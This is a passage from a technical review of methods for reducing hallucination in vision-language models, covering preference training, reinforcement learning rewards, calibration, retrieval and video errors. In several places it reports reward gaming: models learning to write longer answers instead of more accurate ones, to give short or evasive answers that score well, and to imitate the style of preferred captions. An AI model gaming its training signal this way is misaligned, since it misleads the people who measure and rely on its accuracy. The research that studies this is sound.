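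Suppose a photograph shows a spoon beside a plate. The preferred caption is "A plate and a spoon" and the rejected one is "A plate and a fork". The first four words have the same probability in both captions, so only the last word affects the loss. Suppose also that the frozen copy gives "spoon" 30% and "fork" 60%. The loss starts at −log 0.5 = 0.69. If the trained model's probabilities become 60% and 20%, the bracket becomes ln 2 − ln(1/3) = 1.79, and with β = 0.5 the loss is 0.34.

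But the loss would also fall, to 0.46, if "spoon" dropped to 15% and "fork" to 10%, even though the right word would then be half as likely as before. *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that the preferred response often does become less likely during multimodal DPO, and adds a penalty that grows when this happens.

### Human rankings and human corrections

Two real captions rarely differ by only one word. One may give the correct time on a clock but mention a person who isn't in the image, while the other gets the people right and the time wrong. If an annotator prefers the first, DPO raises the probability of the nonexistent person along with the correct time. The captions also differ in style, and the model can lower the loss by imitating the style of the preferred one.

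Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, paid $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons of whole responses. They trained a separate reward model on these comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to train LLaVA to write answers that the reward model scored highly. Better instruction data had already raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMHal-Bench from 1.3 to 1.8 out of 6. Reinforcement learning left it at 1.8, because the model learned to write longer answers instead of more accurate ones. The score rose to 2.1 when the reward model also received human-written captions of the image. That version also penalised long answers and wrong choices on questions with known answers, so the captions may not explain the whole gain.

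Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, asked annotators to correct only the false phrases in a response, so each pair of original and corrected responses differs only where the model was wrong. The researchers collected 1,400 of these pairs using answers from Muffin, an open model, with an average of 2.65 corrections per 64-word answer. In training, they gave the corrected words five times the weight of the others. In a human evaluation of 146 answers, the share with a hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%.

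Half of that fall came from fine-tuning Muffin on the human-labelled VQAv2 questions, which alone brought the rate down to 65.1%, rather than from the corrections. The extra weighting contributed little, since ordinary DPO on the same pairs reached 57.5%, a difference of about three answers from the weighted version.

Yu and colleagues also found that 200 corrections reduced hallucination about as much as 2,200 of Sun and colleagues' rankings. This supports the case for corrections, but they addressed Muffin's own errors, while the rankings compared responses from a different model.

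The RLHF-V paper also says its training makes a model less likely to invent objects that usually belong in a scene, such as a person on a street. For common objects, LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate was 9.2 percentage points higher on images of the matching scene than on all images, while the RLHF-V model's was only 1.7 points higher. Both increases were about 43% in relative terms, however, so the RLHF-V model invented fewer objects in both cases, but the scene had proportionally the same effect on it.

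### Feedback from open models

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, replaced the annotators with an open model:

1. The model in training answers the same question several times.
2. A language model splits each answer into separate claims and turns each claim into a yes/no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
3. A second vision-language model answers these questions from the image.
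4. The answer with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one.

Human evaluators found the preferred answer at least as good as the rejected one in 96.7% of pairs. When the second model scored whole answers instead, the figure was 66.7%.

On Object HalBench, which applies CHAIR to detailed descriptions, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses with an invented object fell from 54.5% to 10.5%. In the human evaluation, which counts errors of every kind, the share with a hallucination fell from 67.1% to 44.5%, so the object benchmark makes the overall improvement look much larger than it is.

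Corrections seem to work best when they fix the trained model's own mistakes and change little else. In a smaller experiment, replacing the preferred answers with human-corrected ones raised the object hallucination rate from 10.1% to 25.7%, even though the corrected answers were more accurate. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model learned superficial differences between human-edited text and its own. *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that false phrases generated by the video model itself made better training examples than ones written by GPT-4o.

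### Training on the phrase alone

Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*, apply the loss only to the phrases that differ. Their method, HALVA, starts with a correct description, such as "a young man in a white shirt", and swaps in false details to make "a young woman in a black dress". For each swapped phrase, the loss is

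−log( p(correct) / (p(correct) + p(false)) ).

In the spoon example, this is −log(0.3 / 0.9) = 1.10 before training and −log(0.6 / 0.8) = 0.29 after it. A second term keeps the model's other predictions close to those of a frozen copy.

Training LLaVA-1.5-7B with HALVA on 21,500 pairs reduced the share of its captions with an invented object from 50.0% to 41.4%, and the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image from 15.4% to 11.7%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the share of mentioned objects that were absent fell only from 13.0% to 12.8%. HALVA preserves other abilities better than some rival methods, but it removes far fewer invented objects than RLAIF-V.

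### Changing the picture instead of the caption

A model can also learn annotators' caption preferences without using the image. Wang and colleagues trained one version of Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 preference pairs with the images and another on the same pairs without them. The two versions scored similarly on MMHal-Bench. To make the model use the image, they added pairs in which the response is the same but the original image is preferred to a random crop of it. On AMBER, 64.9% of Bunny's responses contained a hallucination before training, compared with 58.9% after ordinary DPO and 37.7% after training with the added pairs and the penalty.

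*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) points out a mathematical flaw in applying DPO to pairs with different images. DPO treats a response's reward as β log(p/p₀) + β log Z, where Z depends on the image and the question but not on the response. Two responses to the same image and question share Z, so it cancels when their rewards are subtracted. With two images, the term β log(Z₁/Z₂) remains, and methods such as mDPO ignore it. This shifts the training target by an unknown amount for each pair, though mDPO's results show that training can still succeed.

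Deng and colleagues also object to using generated or retrieved pictures as the second image, because a model can reject those for their style or background. They edit one detail of the original, such as turning the spoon into a fork, so that each caption is right for one image. The model receives both images together, with an instruction to answer about the first or the second, so Z cancels again. They report the best overall performance on five benchmarks. Their 19,453 edited pairs also improved other preference methods, so part of the benefit comes from the data. Only 828 of the pairs concern relations between objects, so the method may do less for errors such as confusing left and right.

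### The strongest results

*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) introduces ViPSy, a method that combines the model's own answers with evidence from the picture. ViPSy has the model caption a photograph several times and generates a new image from each caption. A 72-billion-parameter judge lists what each new image has in common with the original, and the details that recur become a hint. The model then writes several descriptions using the hint, and the judge picks the best-grounded and the worst-grounded. DPO trains the model on this pair without the hint.

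The comparison uses LLaVA-1.5-7B throughout. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of responses that contain a hallucination, and the last two give accuracy on HallusionBench and on CV-Bench, which tests skills such as counting and judging depth. SENTINEL is a 2025 method that checks the model's outputs with object detectors.

| Training | Object HalBench | AMBER | HallusionBench | CV-Bench |
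|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 36.8 | 46.8 | 61.9 |
| Sun and colleagues | 52.6 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 27.8 |
| HALVA | 41.3 | 33.3 | 48.8 | 61.3 |
| RLAIF-V | 8.6 | 15.8 | 35.1 | 42.4 |
| SENTINEL | 5.3 | 13.6 | 47.6 | 61.9 |
| ViPSy | 4.0 | 9.6 | 48.1 | 64.4 |

RLAIF-V nearly eliminated invented objects but lost almost 20 points on CV-Bench, a loss that ViPSy avoided. Some of the losses may reflect the format of the answers rather than weaker vision, because Sun and colleagues' model scored 20.1% on MMStar, which is worse than random guessing among its four options.

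LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, so gains on it are weak evidence about current models. Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, also tested the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Their method, INFUSE, trains the model to represent an image in nearly the same way when parts of it are masked. It also moves the model's representation of its own answers towards corrected responses and away from false ones. With 2,000 of the RLHF-V pairs, INFUSE cut the share of absent objects in Qwen3-VL's AMBER descriptions from 5.9% to 2.9%. On LLaVA-1.6, it beat DPO on 10 of 11 measures when both used the same data, so the pairs are also useful with objectives other than DPO.

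### When a right answer rewards a wrong description

Suppose a model is asked whether a photograph of four people shows more than two. If it reasons "there are three people, so yes", it earns the full reward, and reinforcement learning makes all of its words more likely, including the incorrect "three".

The incentive to describe the image correctly depends on the questions. If the model describes it correctly with probability g, answers correctly with probability a after a correct description and with probability b after a false one, then

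average reward = g × a + (1 − g) × b.

Increasing g raises the reward in proportion to a − b. If the wording of a question reveals most of the answer, a might be 0.9 and b 0.8, and raising g from 50% to 100% would raise the reward from 0.85 to 0.90. If the answer depends on the picture, b might be 0.2 with a still at 0.9, and the same increase in g would raise the reward from 0.55 to 0.90. Training on questions that a model can answer without the image therefore does little to improve its perception.

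### Does longer reasoning weaken attention to the image?

In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from. All eight reasoning models did worse on five perception benchmarks. The one reasoning model whose attention they measured also gave less attention to the image and more to the instructions, and the shift grew as its reasoning got longer. The attention results are weaker evidence, because Cao and colleagues found that total attention to the image is a poor guide to hallucination.

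Length is only part of the explanation. On the study's own perception questions, the two 7-billion-parameter models that had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning wrote the longest reasoning (163 and 188 tokens on average) and had the lowest accuracy (55.7% and 59.2%). The four trained with reinforcement learning alone averaged 90 to 140 tokens and scored 60.3% to 63.3%. Training method and length changed together, so these figures cannot separate their effects.

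Liu and colleagues varied the length of a single model's reasoning by adding or subtracting a fraction of the average difference between its internal activations during long and short reasoning. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy on perception questions rose and then fell. Leaving the reasoning empty gave worse results than allowing a normal amount. The best length was greater for mathematics than for questions about what an image shows, so a single limit would not suit both.

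Reasoning can also help with images. In the tests by Venhoff and colleagues, it improved several models' recall of facts about pictured subjects, probably by making them name the subject first. These gains are compatible with the losses, since a model can name a glacier in a few words after one look at the picture but has to keep using the picture to count people. The eight reasoning models were small and came from one family, so the losses may not carry over to frontier models.

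### Rewards that check perception

Several methods reward perception separately from the final answer. Perception-R1, a 2025 method by Tong Xiao and colleagues, uses a language model to compare the model's reasoning with a list of facts about the image. This can catch the false count of three only if the list includes the number of people. Vision-SR1, by Zongxia Li and colleagues, has the model describe the image and then answer again from the description alone, and rewards it if that answer is right. The description "three people" would pass this test because it still leads to "yes".

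PAPO, by Zhenhailong Wang and colleagues, rewards the model when masking the image changes its predictions, similar to the masking signal in VL-Calibration. This discourages answers that ignore the image, but an answer that depends on the image can still misread it.

*Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) uses preference pairs instead. It elicits hallucinated reasoning and trains the model to prefer reliable reasoning, as well as good responses overall. In the example with four people, the pair could contrast "four, so yes" with "three, so yes", which would earn the same reward if only the final answer were scored.

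### Mistakes by the judge

When a model labels the pairs, its own hallucinations enter the training data. If the judge is also biased toward reporting a fork beside every plate, it will mark the false caption as correct and DPO will reinforce the error. When RLAIF-V used a 12-billion-parameter judge instead of a 34-billion-parameter one, agreement with people fell from 96.7% to 90.0%, and the trained model's object hallucination rate rose from 20.6% to 33.0%.

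The usual argument for letting a model judge its own answers is that checking one claim is easier than writing a whole description. In one supporting result, a 12-billion-parameter model that used its own judgments as feedback cut its object hallucination rate from 19.4% to 4.5%, and its overall rate in the human evaluation from 52.7% to 35.6%. The model evidently could recognise many of its own errors. The remaining errors probably include those it could not recognise, which more feedback from the same judge would not remove.

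An experiment could flip a known share of correct labels, first at random and then only for objects that usually appear in the scene. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many pairs, but mistakes that follow a language prior all reinforce the same error, so at the same rate they should do more harm.

### Short and vague answers

A model can avoid hallucinations by mentioning fewer objects. When Wang and colleagues trained Bunny with the added image pairs and penalty, the share of annotated objects its descriptions covered fell from 75.6% to 67.4%. The share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image halved, from 9.8% to 4.9%, so omission doesn't explain the whole improvement. LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage did not fall.

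Vague answers are harder to detect. Sun and colleagues asked their trained model for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but the motorcycle in the image was parked and had no rider. The model replied that the image did not give enough information to determine the rider's gender. That is better than inventing a man or a woman, but it doesn't make clear that there is no rider. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench, and recommend testing helpfulness as well.

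Developers can correct for answer length. RLAIF-V drops pairs until the preferred and rejected answers differ by less than one word on average. It also uses the trained model's DPO reward to pick the best of 64 answers. The chosen answers were 7.7 words shorter than ordinary ones when the reward was summed over all the words, and 3.9 words longer when it was averaged.

### Damage to calibration

Preference training can make a model's probabilities too extreme. Suppose that in photographs too blurred for the model to tell apart, the object is a spoon 70% of the time and a fork 30% of the time, and that the frozen copy gives the two words equal probability. The labels then favour "spoon" in 70% of pairs. The DPO loss is lowest when the odds of "spoon" against "fork" are

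(0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β).

With β = 1, these odds are the correct 7 to 3. With β = 0.5, as in RLHF-V, they are 5.4 to 1, and with β = 0.1, as in mDPO and RLAIF-V, they are about 4,800 to 1. Training normally stops long before reaching these odds, but it moves the model toward them.

The same problem has appeared in text models. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the model's ECE on a set of exam questions rose from 0.007 after pre-training to 0.074 after training on human feedback. Sun and colleagues say that their training encourages calibration, but their benchmarks don't measure it, and neither do those used for RLHF-V, RLAIF-V or HALVA.

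A developer could recalibrate the finished model on questions with known answers, or add a training stage that uses the RLCR reward. Recalibration would bring the model's confidence back in line with its accuracy, but would not restore any lost ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Measuring ECE and AUROC on the same questions before and after preference training would show whether the training damages calibration, ranking or both.

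### Comparing the kinds of pair

No experiment in these papers compares all the kinds of preference pair under the same conditions. Researchers could start from one current model and one set of images, and train separate copies of the model on ranked answers, corrections of its own answers, swapped phrases and edited images, using the same number of pairs for each. They should report false claims of every kind at equal caption length, along with coverage, general accuracy and calibration.

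For reinforcement learning, the main comparison would be between a reward for the final answer alone and one that also checks the description, using the same questions and limit on reasoning length. People would need to grade the descriptions, including those that led to right answers, because the usual reward reinforces errors in a description when the final answer is right.

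## Can a system choose the right remedy for each error?

A system can partly predict why a multimodal model will get a question wrong, and matching the help to the predicted cause has raised accuracy by more than 30 points. But a much stronger model supplied that help, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the matching. Combining remedies also has side effects. A retrieved passage can raise a model's confidence without raising its accuracy, and a model trained to decline may refuse a question even when a retrieved passage answers it.

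### A tree of failures

Vo and colleagues arrange their tests as a tree of four questions. They first ask whether the model recognises the entity. If it doesn't, they ask whether a damaged image explains the failure. If it does recognise the entity, they ask whether it answers correctly and, if not, whether naming the entity corrects the answer.

They tested Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on 4,863 PopVQA questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 2,116 iNaturalist questions about plants and animals. They first dropped every question that any of the models could answer with a white canvas in place of the picture. The table shows the range across the four models, excluding the damaged images.

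| Outcome | iNaturalist | PopVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Entity not recognised | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Fact unknown | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
| Fact known but not recalled from the image | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Right answer | at most 20.8% | at most 34.9% |

The largest group of errors involves facts the model doesn't know, and outside evidence is the best remedy for these. Errors in which the model knows a fact but fails to recall it are consistent with the late recognition that Venhoff and colleagues describe.

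The recognition test may be too easy, however. It checks the right name against three others from the same broad group, such as other insects. A model that can tell only that a picture shows some kind of grasshopper might accept "horse lubber grasshopper" and reject a moth, a beetle and a wasp. Its later mistake would count as a failure to know or recall a fact, although the model never identified the species. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass the test with too coarse an idea of the entity.

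### Predicting the failure before the answer

Each question in the tree has its own probe, which reads the model's activations before the model writes an answer. The best probes for recognition and image damage read activations at the last image position, and the best ones for the other two questions read them at the last eight positions of the prompt.

The system multiplies the probes' probabilities along the tree. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the model recognises a building, a 30% chance that it then answers correctly, and a 70% chance that a wrong answer would be due to an unknown fact. The probability that the model recognises the building but answers wrongly because it doesn't know the fact is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 39%. This is more likely than a right answer (24%), a recognition failure (20%) or a failure to recall a known fact (17%), so the system would supply the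 fact.

This method scored 49.2 out of 100 on the area under the precision–recall curve, averaged over the five outcomes, compared with 41.2 for a single classifier that chose among all five at once. The weakest probe, for telling unknown facts from unrecalled ones, scored 53.5 against a stated chance level of 49.8.

That chance level looks wrong. On this measure, chance equals the share of cases in the class the probe is meant to detect. The ranges in the table suggest that unrecalled facts make up 17% to 36% of the errors after recognition, so chance should be around 30, or around 70 if the probe is meant to detect unknown facts. The researchers used equal numbers of damaged images and unknown entities, so chance for that comparison should be 50, but they report 31.4. They may have swapped the two baselines, in which case the weakest probe is clearly better than chance.

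The probes also did worse on a kind of question they were not trained on. When trained on PopVQA alone, they scored 84.9 for image damage, 74.7 for recognition and 51.9 for answer success on iNaturalist, compared with 97.0, 86.7 and 62.7 in the main test. A developer would probably need labelled failures for each new subject.

### Matching the help to the failure

If the system predicts that the small model's answer is right, it keeps that answer. Otherwise, GPT-5 provides one of four kinds of help, and the small model answers again.

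| Predicted failure | What GPT-5 does |
|---|---|
| Damaged image | Generates a clearer version of the picture |
| Unknown entity | Looks at the picture, then names and describes the entity |
| Unrecalled fact | Rewrites the question to include the name that the small model gave |
| Unknown fact | Supplies one to three relevant facts about the entity that the small model named |

Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 points across the eight model-dataset pairs. The largest gain was for Qwen3-VL-8B on iNaturalist, from 6.3% to 45.6%, and the smallest was for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on PopVQA, from 31.5% to 62.3%.

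GPT-5's help often comes close to giving the answer. If the question asks where the pale tussock moth is native, for example, a list of relevant facts about the moth will probably include its range. Help with unknown facts accounted for the largest share of the gain in most pairings. Image repair has a different weakness, which is that the detail an image generator appears to restore can be made up.

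### What would isolate the value of routing

Vo and colleagues do not report how GPT-5 would score alone, or what would happen if every question got the same help. A fair test would compare five conditions on the same questions:

- GPT-5 answers by itself.
- GPT-5 names the entity and supplies facts for every question.
- The system assigns the four remedies at random, in the same proportions as the probes do.
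- The probes choose the remedy.
- The true cause of each failure determines the remedy.

Letting the probes choose the remedy for each question may have added little in this experiment over giving every question the same help. Supplying facts also fixes most cases where the model knew a fact but failed to recall it, so mistaking a recall failure for a missing fact wastes some computation but does little harm. Unneeded help can turn right answers into wrong ones, but these models had few right answers to lose, since they answered only 5% to 32% of questions correctly beforehand. Routing should matter more for a model that is usually right.

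Routing can add at most the share of questions that the best single remedy gets wrong and another gets right. This share varies widely. In *Routing Before Looking* (2026), a study of questions about long videos, retrieval alone answered 68.5% correctly and generation without retrieval 63.5%. A perfect router would have reached 81.5%, 13 points more than retrieval alone. Part of that margin may be luck, because a perfect router's answer counts as correct whenever either method guesses right. If two methods guess independently among four options, each is right 25% of the time, but at least one is right 44% of the time.

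*Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026), a text-only study, found almost nothing to gain from choosing between a fine-tuned model and retrieval for each question. The fine-tuned model was right where retrieval was wrong on at most 14 of 2,860 questions, and choosing between them at random lowered accuracy by 3.6 to 5.9 points.

*Regime-Conditional Retrieval* (2026) separates the two effects for text questions that require linking two facts. Adding selected evidence to every search raised the share of needed passages among the top five results by 5.1 points. Adding it only where a router predicted a benefit raised it by another 1.5 points. If routing adds as little with images, most of the 30-point gains came from GPT-5's help rather than the choice of remedy.

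### How retrieval can raise confidence without raising accuracy

Once a passage is in the prompt, a model's confidence partly reflects how clearly the passage states the answer, but a clear answer is little evidence that the passage is about the right subject. If a search for the Louvre pyramid returns the article on the Muttart Conservatory, that article gives an opening year of 1976 just as clearly as the right article would give 1989.

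Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly unaided, with an average confidence of 50%. With a search it always follows the passage and states 90% confidence, but the search finds the right article only 40% of the time. Accuracy stays at 40%, while the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 10 points to 50. A calibrated model would state

confidence = f × u + (1 − f) × m,

where f is now the probability that this particular passage is the right one, and u and m are the chances of a correct answer with a right and a wrong passage. The overconfident model states u and ignores f.

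In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in text models. They gave two 8-billion-parameter models the right passage, either alone or with two unhelpful ones. Irrelevant passages raised the models' average confidence, although they supported no answer. Passages that contradicted the right one left confidence about the same but damaged calibration the most. With ordinary retrieval, average expected calibration error (ECE) was above 0.4 for all four models tested. That figure alone doesn't show that retrieval caused the poor calibration, because small models are often overconfident without it.

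One remedy trains a model on about 2,000 examples to judge whether each passage is useful before answering. This reduced expected calibration error by 10.9% on questions like the training data and by 8.0% on others, though the remaining error is probably still large. When passages conflict, the model should fall back on what it learned in training. A multimodal model can also check which article matches the photograph.

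Search can also make confidence ratings more accurate. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in assigning confidence levels to scientific claims from 48.7% to 89.3%. But this task concerns how well established a claim is, not how likely the model's own answer is to be right. A search might also find the document that the correct rating came from.

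### Scoring an answer with and without its evidence

*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Binz, Soudani and Hasibi, 2026) presents LeMUQ, a method that estimates whether an answer is right by removing parts of the input. The model first answers using the question, the image and one retrieved passage. LeMUQ then calculates how probable the same answer would be without the image, without the passage, and without both.

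Suppose a model answers that a bird lives in the "Canary Islands". The answer has a probability of 90% with both the image and the passage, 88% without the image and 15% without the passage. It therefore comes almost entirely from the passage, and is only as reliable as the match between the passage and the bird. A small language model without access to the image then predicts whether the answer is right, using the question, the passage, the answer and four sets of probabilities, including those from these three conditions.

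They trained the scorer separately for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B, with three search methods and two datasets, E-VQA and InfoSeek. Its average AUROC was 0.880. The same kind of scorer using only the ordinary probabilities reached 0.843, and the entropy of sampled answers reached 0.752, so most of the improvement over entropy came from training on labelled answers. Removing any one of the four sets of probabilities lowered the average by less than 0.01, which suggests that a version that needs less computation would do almost as well.

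A score that compares the model's predictions given the real image with its predictions given a black one did worse than chance, at 0.369. The score is based on the assumption that an answer is unreliable if it hardly changes when the real image is removed. With retrieval, a correct answer may hardly change because the retrieved passage already contains it.

Even with an AUROC of 0.880, most of the answers shown to users could be false, because the two models answered only about 14% of the questions correctly. A threshold at that AUROC might keep 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 questions, the models would get 137 right and 863 wrong, so the system would show about 110 right answers and 173 wrong ones. Binz and colleagues do not report how many questions a system could answer at a given error rate.

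The scorer transfers unevenly between models. When it was trained on Qwen3-VL's answers and applied to LLaVA's, its AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.72, below the simpler scorer's in every case. It also needs token probabilities, which some companies hide.

### A gate on the retrieved evidence

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations in Multimodal Systems through Retrieval-Augmented Reliability-Aware Inference* (Hariharan, Xu and Yan, 2026) reports the share of questions its system answered. The system compares a photograph with about 130,000 labelled pictures from 100 categories. It chooses a category by a vote among the five most similar pictures, giving closer matches more weight. A gate then withholds the answer if the matches are too weak or disagree too much. LLaVA writes the final response, but the figures measure only the category chosen by the vote, so the experiment tests an image classifier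 and not a multimodal model's own statements.

On 5,000 test images, the gate let through 89.04% of the answers, and the error rate among them fell from 14.16% to 11.12%. Of the 548 withheld answers, about 335 were right and 213 were wrong. The gate is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good.

The gate hardly reduced confident errors. Their number fell from 263 to 226, but withholding the same share of answers at random would have left about 234. All the gate's signals come from the same five pictures, so if the search returns five similar pictures of the wrong thing, every signal looks strong. Hariharan and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the gate as a check on the quality of the search, not on the answer.

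*CLIMB* (2026) selects five of 64 retrieved passages, drafts an answer, and refreshes the evidence up to three times. It replaces the answer only if a new one has higher calibrated confidence. Choosing the highest of several imperfect scores makes an overestimate more likely, so a developer should check calibration again on the answers the system keeps.

### Training to decline, with good and bad retrieval

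Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, come closest to testing two remedies together, though only with text. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to refuse questions it could not answer, then varied the documents it received. The table shows the percentage of responses that were correct answers or proper refusals.

| Refusal training | No documents | Ten irrelevant | One helpful, nine irrelevant |
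|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 29.0 | 86.3 |
| Questions alone | 45.7 | 45.7 | 83.0 |
| Questions with irrelevant documents | 48.7 | 62.0 | 78.7 |

Training with irrelevant documents raised the score by 33 points when the search failed and lowered it by 8 when the search succeeded. The real loss is larger, because the last column counts a refusal as proper whenever the model could not have answered from memory, even if it had been given a helpful document. If only right answers are counted, accuracy when the search succeeded fell from 86% to 64%. On these figures, the training helps overall only if the search finds a helpful document for fewer than about 60% of questions.

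Training on questions alone had a different drawback. With ten irrelevant documents, the model refused 67.8% of answerable questions, up from 35.5%. Better refusals also did not bring better calibration. A version trained only with helpful documents never refused in any of the three conditions, but its confidence was among the best calibrated in each.

### A factorial test of the three programmes

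No study covered here varies retrieval, calibration and training data together on one multimodal model. A factorial experiment would test every combination:

| Factor | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ordinary instruction data | The same amount, with corrected captions and unanswerable questions |
| Calibration | Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers | The same training with the RLCR reward |
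| Retrieval | No passage | Passages from one fixed search system |

The eight combinations require only four trained models, because researchers can switch retrieval on and off during testing. For calibration and retrieval, the interaction is

(both − retrieval only) − (calibration only − neither).

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are confident errors with neither calibration nor retrieval, 10% with calibration alone, 25% with retrieval alone and 20% with both. Calibration then reduces confident errors by 20 percentage points without retrieval but only 5 with it, an interaction of 15 points that studies testing each remedy separately would miss.

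Liu and colleagues' results suggest that such an interaction is likely if the model never sees retrieved passages while learning to state its confidence. A third calibration condition should therefore include right, irrelevant and lookalike passages in training, which would add two models. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the unanswerable questions may also interact with retrieval, because a model that has learned to decline may ignore a passage that contains the answer.

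Detecting an interaction takes more data than detecting a simple effect. With accuracy near 50% and 2,000 different questions in each of four conditions, the estimated interaction has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the experiment could miss a 4-point interaction. Asking every version the same questions would reduce the standard error. Researchers should also train each model several times, since the rate of needless refusals can vary greatly between runs.

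*CRAG-MM* (2025) could supply some of the questions. On its single questions, the best model without retrieval reached 37% accuracy but 18% on truthfulness, a score that penalises wrong answers. Simple retrieval raised the best truthfulness score to 32%. The test would also need questions about small details, absent objects, and blank or wrong images, where retrieving a passage should not help.

Before any training, researchers could use the tree of Vo and colleagues to label why the original model fails each question. They could then see which combination fixes which kind of failure, and count the questions that the best combination gets wrong but another reliably gets right. If there are few such questions, a developer can use the best combination for everything and doesn't need a router.

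## Do remedies tested on still images work for video, sound and agents?

Some remedies tested on still images do, but the gains vary widely and most tests use short clips. Models also make new kinds of error with video and sound. They can put events in the wrong order, infer an action from a scene or a sound from a picture, or miss something that happened between two frames. An agent acts on what it sees, so it can carry one such mistake into every later step.

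### What happens between the frames

Suppose a program samples one frame per second from a video in which a guard waves from 10.2 to 10.7 seconds. The frames at 10 and 11 seconds show the guard standing still, so the model receives no frame of the wave. If an event starts at a random moment and lasts d seconds, and the frames are g seconds apart, the chance that a frame catches it is d/g, or 1 if d is at least g. For a half-second wave sampled at one frame per second, the chance is 50%. Two frames per second would always catch it. But if 256 frames are spread evenly over a 24-minute video, the gap is 5.6 seconds and the chance falls to 9%.

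Many actions leave a visible trace, such as a lamp that is off in one frame and on in the next. The frames show that the action happened, but they may not show when. If someone turns on a lamp and opens a notebook two seconds later, frames taken five seconds apart have a 40% chance of including one from between the two actions. Without that frame, both changes first appear in the same frame, so the model cannot determine from the frames which came first.

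In *EvOrderBench*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models admit when video frames don't show which of two actions came first. They took 579 pairs of actions from real videos and chose different sets of frames from each video, some that establish the order and some that don't. They told the models to answer "unclear" unless the frames established the order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and the last column covers a subset of the cases in the column before it.

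| Model | Frames show the order | Frames don't show it | Only one action visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V4.7 | 93.9 | 21.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88.6 | 32.9 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 93.3 | 68.4 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 95.0 | 83.3 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8 | 91.3 | 91.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.7 | 96.9 | 96.2 |

The best open models put events in order almost as well as the closed ones, but they guess far more often when the evidence is missing. Those guesses would earn credit on an ordinary test. Depending on the model, 58% to 84% of the answers that stayed the same when the researchers swapped the option letters matched the true order.

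Reasoning helped a great deal, but it also introduced a new error. When a clip began after the first action, the result of that action was already visible, and reasoning models often answered that it came first. Feng and colleagues count this as wrong because the question covers only what happens within the clip. Many users would accept the inference, so this part of the gap depends on a strict scoring rule.

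With the strictest, most explicit prompt, Gemma 4's correct refusals rose from 68.3% to 94.5%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 56.6% to 18.8%. The researchers chose the frames deliberately, so the results do not show how often ordinary sampling produces such cases.

### Error types in video

The survey by Huang and colleagues covers 19 benchmarks for hallucination in video. The scores below are the best it lists for one or two benchmarks of each kind.

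| Error | Benchmarks | Best scores listed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order, duration or count | 8 | 81.2% (VidHalluc), 37.8% (VideoHallucer) |
| People or scenes mixed up | 3 | 53.1% (ELV-Halluc) |
| Action or event inferred from context | 5 | 91.9% (EventHallusion) |
| Sound and picture in conflict | 3 | 83.9% (AVHBench) |

In the third kind of error, a model judges motion from language priors rather than from the video. In one synthetic video, someone shoots a watermelon and it stays whole, but a model may still report that it broke. In a study of video captions, wrong actions accounted for 38.3% of the errors.

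Some of these scores are out of date. The 37.8% on VideoHallucer is for Gemini 1.5, and *STRAND* (2026) reports 67.5% for GPT-5 and 63.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models still struggle with exact timing. *TOC-Bench* (2026) found that models could often judge whether an event had occurred but were less reliable at counting repeated events or working out the exact order of events, while people did well at both. In *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026), more than half of the models did worse than chance at placing frames in time.

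### Hearing what the picture suggests

Leng, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, built a benchmark called CMM from 1,200 samples of video, audio or both. Each sample has two yes/no questions, one about something present and one about something absent. In one clip, a person plans a woodworking project with a hammer in view. Models falsely detected hammering, although the soundtrack contains only speech and birdsong. In another, thunder led them to detect lightning that the video doesn't show.

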